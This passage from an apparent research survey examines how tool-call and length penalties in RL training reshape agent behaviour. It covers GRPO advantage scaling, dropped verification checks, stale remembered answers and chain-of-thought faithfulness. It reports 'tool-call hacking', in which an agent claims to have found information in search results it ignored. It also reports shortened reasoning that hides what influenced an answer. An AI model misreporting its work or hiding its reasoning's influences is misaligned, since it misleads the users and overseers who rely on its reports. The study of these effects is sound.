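When some attempts are wrong, a penalty of 0.01 per call affects the advantage much less than correctness does. The advantages of correct attempts with one call and with three differ by 0.04, compared with 2 when every attempt is correct. At 0.5 per call, a correct attempt with three calls has the same advantage as a wrong one with one call, so training doesn't distinguish between them.

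Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, analyse groups that contain both correct and incorrect attempts. They show that variation in correctness makes the effect of a small tool-call penalty negligible, and conclude that mild penalties can't stop an agent from overusing tools. But their derivation doesn't apply when every attempt in a group is correct, and a mild penalty then has its full effect.

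Groups in which every attempt is correct become common as an agent improves. An agent that is right 60% of the time gets eight independent attempts all right on 2% of questions. At 90% accuracy this rises to 43%, and at 95% to 66%. These groups would produce no update without a penalty, because all their scores would be equal. The penalty makes them produce full-sized updates that depend only on efficiency, much as WebThinker's efficiency pairs predominate when the agent usually succeeds.

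The guess-or-check example shows what this can do to checking. Suppose that four of eight attempts guess and four check, that they succeed or fail independently, and that the check costs 0.01 points. The table gives the average lead of checking over guessing, first in the raw scores and then in the advantages:

| Accuracy of a guess and of a checked answer | Lead in raw scores | Lead in advantages |
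|---|---|---|
| 60% and 95% | +0.34 | about +0.6 |
| 90% and 99% | +0.08 | about −1.0 |

In the second row, checking removes nine out of ten errors, which easily justifies its penalty. Checking has a higher raw score on average, but guessing has a higher average advantage. This is because all eight attempts are correct in 63% of groups, and in those groups the attempts that check always score lower because of the penalty.

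With only two attempts per group, the division discards everything except the sign of the difference between the two scores, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026). A preference pair contains the same information, so the first row would favour guessing, as it did under WebThinker's rule.

Dividing rewards by their spread also magnifies bonuses for extra calls. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes a search agent that earns 0.5% more for each call it makes, up to 15%, provided its answer earns some reward. These limits keep the bonus small in the raw score, but in a group of equally good answers, dividing by the spread would give the same advantages even if the bonus were ten times larger.

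### Ways to keep the price

The most direct remedy is to subtract the mean and leave out the division. In the example with eight correct attempts, the advantages would then be ±0.01 or ±0.5, depending on the size of the penalty. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *GDPO* that the training method Dr. GRPO and the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 both do this. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in a direct comparison on open-ended tasks, rewards improved faster and peaked higher without the division. But when Liu and colleagues left out the division while training a small model to call tools, the model learned to make correct calls but did not learn the required output format.

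GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, converts correctness and length into separate advantages, then multiplies each by its weight. If all eight attempts at a question are correct, the correctness advantage is zero and the length advantage keeps its weight, so a weight of 0.01 has a hundredth of the effect of a weight of 1. The last step divides by the spread across the whole batch of questions, so the weight would cancel again if every question in the batch had only correct attempts.

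Yan and colleagues also keep the two advantages separate, and calculate the tool-use advantage among correct attempts only. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this cut their image-analysis agent's tool use from 98% to 2% while accuracy rose. The weight still has an effect in their method, but the tool-use advantage may still not reflect how many calls were saved. If half the correct attempts make 19 calls and half make 20, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half made one call and half made three.

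A tolerance can prevent the problem by leaving no differences to magnify. ThinkPrune gives every correct answer within its limit the same score. In *Synthesize and Reward*, the efficiency penalty is zero for every attempt within the budget, although the term for tool names can still give those attempts different rewards.

Other designs adjust the penalty's strength to the group of attempts. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) sets it so that a top-scoring answer of average length doesn't get a negative advantage, but this guarantee can fail when every attempt gets the top score. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, multiply the penalty by the share of attempts that are correct, so it is weak on hard questions and at full strength when every attempt succeeds. On four sets of factual questions, their 7-billion-parameter agent made 28% fewer tool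 calls than with plain GRPO, and its exact-match accuracy rose from 35.5% to 41.2%. On mathematics, accuracy rose by about three points and the number of calls hardly changed. The method also changes how the agent samples attempts and how much each token counts, so the adjusted penalty may explain only part of the gain.

Ye and colleagues' method, CARE-PO, keeps the usual GRPO procedure but adds to every group an earlier successful trajectory with at least five calls, which widens the spread of call counts. With a fixed penalty per call, adding a correct ten-call trajectory to the eight attempts in the example would change their advantages from +1 and −1 to +0.70 and −0.04, making three calls roughly neutral.

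CARE-PO also sets each task's call budget before training, so the budget doesn't shrink as the agent learns to make fewer calls. Failed attempts can earn partial credit for the evidence they find, but this credit is capped so that every failure scores below every success. On GAIA, the 9-billion-parameter version averaged 4.4 calls and 43.8% accuracy at its more thorough setting, compared with 8.3 calls and 40.2% before training. The same model lost accuracy on four sets of simpler questions, where there were fewer wasted calls to remove.

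## When fewer tool calls means fewer checks

Studies of tool-call penalties usually report how many calls an agent makes and how often it is right. These numbers don't show which calls the agent stopped making. An agent can lower its count by dropping repeated searches, but also by no longer checking its answers, answering from memory, packing several requests into one call, reasoning at length instead of using a tool, or giving up tools altogether. Researchers have observed some of these changes, but others are only inferred from the incentive.

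### What a confirming check is worth

A check affects the score of a final answer only when it changes that answer. In the guess-or-check example, the agent's first answer is right on 60 questions out of 100. If checking corrects 35 of the 40 wrong answers and never makes a right answer wrong, those 35 checks add points. The 60 checks that confirm a right answer add none, and a tool-call penalty subtracts points for them.

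Confirming checks are still useful to anyone who has to act on the answer. Suppose the remaining five checks each confirm a wrong answer. The agent then has 65 confirmed answers, 60 of them right, so a confirmed answer has a 92% chance of being right, compared with 60% before the check. A grader that only compares the answer with a reference doesn't measure this improvement, and neither does Tool-Light's Necessity score, which fewer calls can only raise.

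The incentive implies that a penalty can discourage such checks, but a brief search for direct evidence found no experiments that count verification steps or test runs in coding or research agents before and after efficiency training. Some may exist.

Indirect evidence suggests that discouraging tool calls can also discourage useful checks. When Xie and colleagues prompted a research agent to avoid repeated checks and limit its calls, its accuracy on GAIA fell by about two points. Removing WebThinker's check and edit tools made its reports less coherent. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when an image question-answering agent's reward for using tools depended on its answer, it called them only when they directly affected the final answer, which would exclude calls that merely confirm it.

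### How correctness grows with the call budget

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested 12 search agents. For each search, a language model wrote one document, and the researchers controlled how often these documents were true, relevant and from a credible-looking source. They used 200 HotpotQA questions, which link facts from Wikipedia, and 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, which require longer searches. Each agent could make up to 100 searches per question.

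They then recalculated the scores for lower call limits. The share of correct answers rose with the limit, and the ranking of the agents became reasonably stable only after about 50 calls. Agents set to high reasoning effort kept improving beyond that.

The recalculation partly guarantees this rise. If an agent made 30 searches before answering, its answer counts as a failure under a limit of 20, so raising the limit can only add correct answers. The curve doesn't show whether the agent needed all 30 searches, or whether it would have answered correctly if training had taught it to stop sooner.

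More searching didn't always help, either. With fully reliable documents, GPT-5-mini answered 81% of questions correctly at medium effort but 63% at high effort, where it reached the 100-search limit without answering in 32% of runs. Pressure to finish earlier might well have improved its score.

*DeepStress* also includes a condition in which an agent can check claims by searching repeatedly. Half of the documents contain false claims. The true documents all draw on the same evidence, but the researchers did not make the false ones agree with each other, so an agent can look for the claim that recurs.

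Suppose that a single document is enough to answer the question and that false documents never agree. An agent that trusts its first document makes one search and is right half the time. An agent that waits until two documents agree makes four searches on average and is always right. Its last search only confirms a claim it has already seen.

How much a penalty discourages this strategy depends on the penalty's shape. If another attempt happened to succeed with one search, OTC gives a correct answer with four searches 0.59 points, more than the 0.50 that trusting the first document earns on average, while SlimSearcher's tool factor gives it only 0.09. But if the agent trains only on reliable documents, the second search never changes the answer, so any penalty trains the agent to trust the first document.

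### A penalty that grows as questions get easier

A developer could try to protect useful calls by penalizing extra ones mainly on questions that the agent finds easy. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen and colleagues estimate this from 16 attempts at each question. In at least two of them, the prompt forbids tools and the software blocks any call, which shows whether the agent can succeed unaided. A correct attempt with c calls then earns

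$$r = d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta\,(c - c_{\min})}$$

Here d is the share of attempts that fail, and c_min is the fewest calls in any correct attempt. The penalty strength β is 1 in the main experiments. An attempt with no calls never loses points for efficiency.

| Share of attempts that are correct | No extra calls | One extra call | Two extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 16 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
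| 8 of 16 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 16 of 16 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

In the guess-or-check example, a checked answer would average about 0.48 points and a guess 0.60, so training would favour guessing. The formula also depends on the number of extra calls, not their proportion. If the agent always solves a question and its shortest attempt uses ten searches, an eleventh search is penalised as much as a second search on a question that needs one.

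Chen and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on nine sets of mathematics and factual questions. Compared with plain GRPO, average scores rose by 7% to 10% in relative terms, and tool calls fell by 18% to 25%.

They also retrained the 7-billion-parameter model without the penalty, keeping the rest of the method:

| Benchmark | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Calls without | Calls with |
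|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.0% | 42.5% | 3.49 | 1.99 |
| MATH | 87.6% | 90.0% | 1.06 | 1.03 |

On HotpotQA, the penalty removed 43% of the searches and accuracy rose, so many of those searches were probably useless. On MATH, accuracy rose by 2.4 points although the number of calls hardly changed, so better decisions about when to use tools can't easily explain that gain. Some of the improvement may have another cause, such as chance. When Chen and colleagues made the penalty much stronger, accuracy fell.

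The results give little sign that the agent learned to recognize easy mathematics questions. GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, and the untrained model solves 90.2% of them without tools. After training, the agent still made 1.01 calls per GSM8K problem, about the same as on the much harder AIME problems. It seems to have learned to make one call per mathematics problem. Chen and colleagues say that measuring overuse properly would require a set of questions graded by difficulty.

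Their count of tool calls also can't show whether agents checked their answers more or less. An agent makes one call whether it runs a program to confirm an answer it worked out in its reasoning or relies on the program for the answer and never checks it.

### When the remembered answer is out of date

Rewarding attempts that don't use tools creates a problem that only appears later. Suppose a model learned in training that a certain bank pays 4% interest on savings. When it attempts a question about this rate several times, it sometimes answers "4%" from memory and sometimes looks up the rate and gives the same answer.

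Every attempt is correct, so WebThinker's rule ranks the ones without a search above the others. Chen and colleagues' reward gives an attempt 1 point if it has no search and 0.37 if it has one. The agent doesn't learn from these attempts why it should look up the rate, because the lookup never changes the answer during training.

The bank then cuts its rate to 3%. A user asks the trained agent what the bank pays, and the agent answers "4%" without searching. Skipping the search earned full marks in training, but here one search would have prevented the error.

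The damage can start during training if the reference answers are out of date. If the bank cuts its rate while the reference answer stays at 4%, an attempt that searches the live web will find the right rate, and the grader will mark it wrong. The agent then learns to prefer its memory over searching, even if the developer judges attempts by correctness alone.

In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied when people think an agent should look information up again because time has passed. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a related question, and kept 1,864 after quality checks. They then made three versions of each conversation, with different amounts of time before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or call the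 tool again.

The length of the gaps depended on how fast the information changes:

| Type of information | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes slowly | a bank's interest rate | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Changes from time to time | hotel rooms and prices | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Changes constantly | stock market orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

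(These are averages, and the actual gaps varied around them.)

The judges agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement). Cheng and colleagues expected each judge's preference to stay the same or move towards a new call as the time gap grew, and rejected surveys that repeatedly broke this pattern. For example, a judge who preferred a fresh lookup of an interest rate after three months should also prefer one after a year.

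A model's memory is often older than the longest of these gaps, because training data end months before release and people keep using the model for months afterwards. According to the judges' instructions, even a list of United Nations members, their example of very static information, might need a new lookup about once a year. So the agent in the savings example should search.

This applies the judgements to a somewhat different case, because Cheng and colleagues studied search results that had become old during a conversation, not facts learned in training. Memory is probably the harder case, since remembered facts often lack the date that a search result can carry.

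Even with a timestamp on every message, none of the 18 models tested scored above 65% on a scale where random choice gives 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. These scores cover only the conversations on which the judges clearly agreed. Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not the judges wanted a new call. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts from six Qwen3 models included a timestamp.

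Cheng and colleagues used a version of DPO to train five open models on preference pairs from 50 of their 76 scenarios, and the models' agreement with the judges rose sharply on the other 26. The labels in these pairs depend on how old the information is, so an agent can learn both to make calls and to skip them, whereas it would learn only to skip them if the labels depended on the number of calls.

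The models in this experiment had no tool-call penalty, so the link between a penalty and outdated answers is inferred from the incentive rather than observed. But agents do rely on memory. When Rousseau and colleagues filled every document with false claims, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 66% when it had no search tool. On BrowseComp-Plus, where memory is of little use, it answered 2% correctly without search.

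A drop in searching can therefore go unnoticed on a benchmark like HotpotQA, because its reference answers are as old as many of the facts in the model's memory. Answering from memory probably accounts for only part of the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' agent, which matched the reference answer on 42.5% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.6% for the untrained model without tools. But exact matching is strict, and with a more lenient grader, Rousseau and colleagues found that two search agents of the same size and model family answered about a third of the questions from memory.

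WebThinker and Tool-Light reduce the risk by discarding questions that the original model can answer unaided, so few preference pairs favor a remembered answer over one the model looked up. Chen and colleagues' method instead adds attempts without tools and gives them full marks when they succeed.

### Fewer calls for the same work

An agent can also make fewer tool calls without doing less work. It might put two questions into one search, or write one program that performs a calculation and tests the result. A penalty on the number of calls encourages both.

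Researchers have observed something close to this without any penalty. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes agents that learn to operate a computer by reinforcement learning. During training, their calls per turn rose from about one to between 1.4 and 1.9, though nothing in the reward encouraged the change. Their trajectories became 33% to 45% shorter while performance stayed the same.

Putting several calls in one turn saves money because the model processes its history fewer times, but it doesn't reduce the total number of calls. To reduce that total, the agent has to pack several requests into a single call. Tool-call penalties give agents an incentive to do this, but for now that incentive is the only basis for thinking they do.

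Packing requests into one call is harmless when they don't depend on each other. In the clownfish example they do, because the agent couldn't ask for the zip code of Fred Howard Park until its first search had named the park. A program that calculates an answer and tests it also counts as one call, so a lower count doesn't prove that the agent checks less. But the test is weaker if the agent writes it before seeing the result and makes the same mistake in both the calculation and the test.

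An agent can also save calls by reasoning for longer. WebThinker's tool criterion doesn't account for length, so it can rank a much longer attempt above a shorter one that makes more calls. An agent might then learn to do a long calculation in writing when a short program would be safer.

Agents do learn to work without tools. The image-analysis agent of Yan and colleagues almost stopped using them, and its accuracy rose. But the available measurements count somewhat against the prediction that agents reason at greater length to make up for missing calls. Chen and colleagues' agent used fewer tokens and fewer calls than agents trained with GRPO or a similar algorithm. In the *ToolSciVer* experiment, adding OTC's efficiency term halved response length.

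### Giving up tools altogether

Some agents stop using tools almost completely. This happened to the largest model that Ye and colleagues trained with OTC, and to SlimSearcher's agent without its correctness gate. Chen and colleagues argue that strong penalties early in training can cause such a collapse, because they discourage an agent from exploring tools before it has learned what they are good for, but they don't test this.

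A collapse can also happen with no penalty. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, trained a model that can zoom into images and run code. They first had it imitate one of three sets of 2,000 examples. The examples with tools contained one call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. All three versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers:

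| Calls per example with tools | Questions with tool use, before | After | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 59.3% | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5% | 20.8% | 47.4% | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | 43.5% | 66.2% |

Giving up tools helped the model that had imitated the examples with the most calls, because it had learned to call tools often but not well. Before reinforcement learning, it answered 63.5% of questions correctly when the researchers took its tools away, 20 points more than with them.

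Hu and colleagues explain the trend with a simplified model of training. Let I be the share of attempts that use a tool, C the accuracy of those attempts, and D the accuracy of attempts without tools. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\,(1-I)\,(C-D)$$

Tool use grows if attempts with tools are more accurate and shrinks if they are less accurate. A price on calls fits easily into this equation. If each call costs λ points and attempts with tools make m calls on average, the same derivation gives

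$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\,(1-I)\,(C-\lambda m-D)$$

Tools now have to raise accuracy by more than λm, or the agent will use them less and less. They may not raise it that much early in training. Suppose an inexperienced agent is right 50% of the time with tools and 45% without, makes two calls per attempt, and loses 0.05 points for each call. The last bracket is 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.45 = −0.05, so tool use shrinks. If the agent had first practised until it was right 70% of the time with tools, the bracket would be +0.15 and tool use would grow. An agent that rarely uses tools gets little practice with them, so an early penalty could keep it from ever reaching 70%.

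Some evidence suggests that early rewards have lasting effects. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, one agent received rewards for using tools only in the first stage of training. It still made about three to five calls per question in the second stage, while an agent trained only on correctness stayed near one. An early penalty may similarly keep tool use low later in training, but that would need its own test.

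### Asking a judge which calls are necessary

A developer could penalize only unnecessary tool calls instead of every call. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Spurious Tool Use* to correct agents that learn to call a tool because of an irrelevant feature of the prompt.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for code. In one run, they added a label resembling a web-index reference to every factual question, and the agent came to associate the label with searching. On grade-school mathematics problems, its search rate was 0.9% without the label and 40.1% when the label was added to the same problems.

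This happened only under certain conditions. The mathematics problems carried labels that suggested programming, but these had little effect, apparently because the agent made almost no progress on the problems and never learned to use code reliably. The habit largely disappeared once the researchers weakened the link between one of the search cues and the factual questions to 70%.

To remove the habit, they had another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge each call. The model being trained got 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.5 points for every call judged unnecessary. With this penalty, searches on the labelled mathematics problems fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. Each result comes from a single training run, but the drop in searches was similar for all three search cues they tried.

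The judge is much less suited to recognizing a useful check. Its instructions define a call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without using that tool at some point, and they explicitly list "double-checking" as unnecessary. The judge also receives only the question, the tool's name and the tool's input. Without the agent's reasoning or earlier results, it can't determine whether the agent already has an answer.

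Three calls from earlier examples show what this would mean in practice. The verdicts below follow from the instructions and are not the results of running the judge:

| Call | What it does | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Third search in the clownfish example | Confirms the answer | Necessary, because the question requires a search |
| Program that counts the whole numbers with a square root between 2 and 3.5 | Confirms the answer | Unnecessary, because a competent model can count them |
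| Search to verify the formula for simplicial volume | Reveals that the agent needs another theorem | Uncertain, because a competent model may know the mathematics |

The first two calls do the same job, but the judge would probably give them opposite verdicts. It in effect decides whether the question needs the tool, which is weak evidence of whether the agent needs the call. The judge would approve a useless repeat of the clownfish search as easily as a careful check.

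In the simplicial volume example, a penalty would discourage the search that the agent needed to get the answer right. The agent searched twice, once to verify the formula and once to find the missing theorem. If the judge considered both searches unnecessary, the correct answer would score 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with no searches.

The size of the penalty also matters. In the guess-or-check example, checking scores higher than guessing as long as the penalty for the extra call is below 0.35 points. At 0.5, a checked answer averages 0.45 points and a guess 0.60, so the agent would learn to guess whenever the judge treats the check as unnecessary. Yang and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy, but they measured needless searches on mathematics problems, where a search was rarely a useful check.

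A judge with more context could do better. Hu and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol decide whether an agent's first call was justified, based on the question and the information the agent had just before the call. A developer could extend this to later calls by having the judge assess whether the agent had good reason to doubt its answer and whether the call could have shown that the answer was wrong. The judge would have to assess the check without seeing its result, or it would again credit only checks that caught an error.

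### Calls that the agent doesn't rely on

Much of the case for penalizing tool calls is that agents often ignore the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. An agent trained to produce well-formed calls and correct answers can do both without using its search results.

Ma and colleagues retrained a research agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools. By the end, 94.6% of its tool calls were web searches, and only 3.2% used the browser to open the pages it had found. They also replaced the content of search results with the word "content". In their example, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next step. They say they saw this pattern consistently, but they don't report how often.

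Hu and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol judge how their agents used the results of programs that had run successfully on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions. The agent that had imitated the examples with the most calls used 41.9% of these results correctly, while one that had imitated only the examples with the most reasoning before each call used 71.3% correctly. If an agent misreads or ignores a result, the call helps it little, and a penalty that removes such calls may do no harm.

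Ma and colleagues' remedy, Proof-of-Use, rewards the agent for relying on evidence and does not penalize tool calls. After each result, the agent must say whether it was helpful and cite the passages it used. The software then sometimes replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how much less likely the agent is to call the result helpful. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, this part of the reward is 0.6. Other parts reward valid citations, answers that the cited evidence supports, and correct answers.

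On HotpotQA, the Proof-of-Use agent answered 67.2% of questions correctly, compared with 61.7% for DeepResearcher with the same general tools. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar set of questions, it answered 78.0% correctly, compared with 67.4%. The rewards may not account for the whole difference, because the Proof-of-Use agent began by imitating attempts from GPT-5, though with imitation alone it answered only 45.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly.

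This citation reward would treat a confirming check better than a count of calls does. If a second source supports the answer, the agent can cite it and earn the same credit as for any other useful result. The reward is an average over all steps, so the agent can't raise it just by adding calls.

The same method could show whether a checking call works as a check. A researcher could replace the call's result with one that contradicts the agent's answer and see whether the agent investigates or changes its answer. If the third clownfish search had returned a second park and the agent had still answered 34689, dropping that search would not have made the answer less reliable.

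## When shorter reasoning hides errors and influences

A length penalty pushes a model to shorten its chain of thought, where it works out its answer and where people can read how it reached that answer. Under this pressure, the model might check itself less and make more mistakes, answer the same question less consistently, or leave out something that influenced its answer, such as a user's opinion. Accuracy scores mainly reveal the extra mistakes, so a model can score as well as before and still be harder to oversee.

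### Fewer second thoughts

Models often begin a self-correction with a word such as "Wait" or "But", so researchers count these words. *ExpThink* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that shortens reasoning. After training, nine such words and phrases appeared 78.8% less often, and "Wait" alone fell by 86%. Reasoning steps fell less, from 218 to 81 per answer, so the nine also became about 43% rarer per step. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%.

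*ConPress* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a method that fine-tunes the model without a length penalty. Words linked to exploring and verifying became rarer even per 100 words, while words linked to planning stayed about as common.

Luc Feron and a co-author describe a likely reason in *side effects of length penalty in rl*. They trained two small models on mathematics with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. The longest correct attempt at a problem usually contained more uses of "wait" per token than the shortest correct attempt. Rewarding shorter attempts therefore also rewarded expressing less doubt.

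Much of the lost checking was probably redundant. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that reflection mostly confirms what a model has already worked out and rarely changes the final answer. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) counted checking words before and after the right answer first appeared, and both counts rose during ordinary reinforcement learning. The earlier words may come from checks that helped the model find the answer, but the later ones often come from rechecking an answer that was already right.

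A model could also cut much of its text without giving up any checks. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) attributes 49.0% of reasoning steps to an inefficient path and only 6.6% to verification or exploration. But the word counts in *ExpThink* and *ConPress* suggest that training doesn't cut only the inefficient steps.

Expressions of doubt sometimes help keep a model's reasoning robust. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested the effect of altering a model's reasoning partway through. Paraphrasing it made most models' reasoning about 60% shorter. The paper links the shortening to reduced doubt, which led models to stop early and made them less robust.

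Feron and a co-author saw a model give up a careful method for a quicker one. They gave Qwen3-4B a 2,500-token text with one misspelled word and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before training, the model recited every word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the length penalty, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of its wrong answers, the trained model had judged the text paragraph by paragraph and found no errors. With 100 attempts per model, that is eight failures, nearly enough to explain the ten extra errors. The trained model could still do the careful check, because it returned to its original method when the prompt told it to think step by step.

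Some methods try to remove only useless checks. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalizes reflection it classifies as unnecessary, and *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that a model should check most where past experience suggests errors are likely. Both need a good estimate of where errors occur, which a plain length penalty doesn't provide.

### Which questions lose accuracy

The effect of shorter reasoning depends on how hard a question is for the model. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared long and short solutions to the same mathematics questions. Length made little difference on questions a model solved almost always or almost never. On questions it solved 25% to 75% of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of its correct solutions and lower for much shorter or much longer ones. This doesn't prove that extra length causes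 errors, since a model may write more because it is already struggling.

The researchers then trained models with a reward that penalizes length in both right and wrong answers. Reasoning became shorter at every level of difficulty. Accuracy often rose on questions the model had solved 25% to 50% of the time, and fell slightly on the easiest ones.

Under the penalty, Qwen3-4B's reasoning first became shorter with no loss of correctness. With longer training, its average length rose again, mainly because its wrong answers grew longer. The researchers suspect that continued pressure from the penalty damaged the model's ability to complete a solution.

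Their alternative splits the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. It penalizes length if the shorter half is more accurate, rewards length if the longer half is, and ignores length if the two are equally accurate. When every attempt is correct, the halves tie and the length term disappears. This avoids the problem in GRPO where a tiny penalty has its full effect once all attempts succeed. The weakness is that one wrong attempt among many correct ones determines whether the whole group is rewarded or penalized for length. On Qwen3-4B, the method cut reasoning by up to 37% compared with the untrained model.

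A model can often shorten its reasoning considerably with little loss of accuracy. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that still solved grade-school problems with 90% less reasoning. It also reports that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs.

The accuracy tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues show such a collapse. They trained three models with ThinkPrune, L1 and Kimi's reward, the three length penalties described earlier. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets:

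| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% (4,406) | 89% (5,497) | 92% (5,050) |
| ThinkPrune | 91% (1,781) | 93% (1,061) | 93% (3,410) |
| Kimi's reward | 91% (855) | 90% (893) | 90% (1,467) |
| L1, target of 3,000 | 87% (2,687) | 87% (2,474) | 67% (1,422) |
| L1, target of 1,000 | 70% (429) | 75% (752) | 71% (1,292) |
| L1, target of 512 | 68% (347) | 69% (436) | 68% (1,231) |

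Kimi's reward removed 81% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning and cost it one percentage point. L1 with its lowest target removed 92% and cost 24 points.

Length can't explain everything, though. With Kimi's reward, Olmo3-7B wrote 1,467 tokens on average and was right 90% of the time. With L1 and a target of 3,000 tokens, it wrote about as much but was right only 67% of the time. It also wrote less than half the length the prompt asked for, so L1 training seems to have gone badly on this model.

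### Predicting a model from its reasoning

Faithfulness is how accurately the chain of thought reflects what determines the model's answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether the reasoning helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

Their questions mostly describe a person and ask for a prediction, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will leave. There are seven such datasets, one of which asks whom a self-driving car should spare. An observer, which is another language model, sees one question and the tested model's answer. It then predicts the tested model's answer to a similar question, first without and then with the original chain of thought. If the observer is right with probability a₀ without the reasoning and a₁ with it, the score is

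$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

The score is the share of the possible improvement in observers' accuracy that the reasoning provides. For untrained Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 77.8%, which is 9.5 of a possible 31.7 points, so the score is 29.8%.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested each L1 model with three different length targets. Together with ThinkPrune and Kimi's reward, this gives five settings per model and 15 in all:

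| Model | Untrained | ThinkPrune | Kimi's reward | L1, 512 | L1, 1,000 | L1, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 29.6% | 33.1% | 30.6% | 26.4% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.7% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 26.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4% | 38.5% | 29.7% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. It rose in one, from 29.8% to 33.1%, when Kimi's reward shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%. It hardly changed in the other three.

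This happened mainly because the models had become less consistent. If a model answers the same question "yes" six times out of ten and "no" four times, no explanation can help an observer predict its answer more than 60% of the time. To measure this limit, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the score of an ideal observer that always guesses the most common one.

For Qwen3-4B, training with Kimi's reward lowered the ideal observer's score from 64.0% to 49.2%. The real observers had been getting about half of the ideal score. If that ratio had held, inconsistency alone would have lowered their score by about 7.6 points. Their score actually fell by about 9.5 points, so inconsistency explains roughly 80% of the fall. By the same calculation, inconsistency explains more than half of the fall in eight of the 11 settings that lost faithfulness.

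Changes in faithfulness also correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). The 15 settings come from only nine training runs on three models, so these correlations rest on fewer than 15 independent observations.

Olmo3-7B's explanations for its answers about diabetes remained plausible but became misleading after L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens. Before training, the model answered "yes" for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and "no" for 99% of the others, and it cited glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training, it answered "yes" in 91% of samples for diabetic glucose levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. It still cited prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Faithfulness on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

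Training could also make a model more consistent. On a dataset about bank customers, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and faithfulness rose by around 20 points.

Some reasoning became less informative, which mattered most when a small change to the question changed the model's answer. Even before training, the reasoning made observers slightly worse at predicting such changes. In one case, two patients differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes. Untrained Olmo3-7B answered "no" for the patient with low risk and "yes" for the one with medium risk. Its reasoning about the first patient had dismissed genetic risk, so all three observers wrongly predicted "no" for the second. After training, the reasoning lowered the observers' accuracy on such cases by a further three to eight points in 10 of the 15 settings.

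A model can lose accuracy without its reasoning becoming less faithful. With L1's lowest length target, Qwen3-8B lost 24 points on MATH-500, yet its reasoning remained about as useful as before for predicting its answers on the seven datasets. Developers checking whether shorter reasoning has done harm therefore need to test accuracy and faithfulness separately.

Brevity can make a model less consistent even without training. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, either told two Qwen3 models to stay within a token budget or made them skip their reasoning. They then varied a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as whether the user had a free or a paid account. The models changed their answers more often under both kinds of brevity, even after the researchers subtracted the normal variation between repeated answers. When the models skipped their reasoning,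 misleading hints changed their answers almost twice as often as usual.

### Whether the reasoning admits an influence

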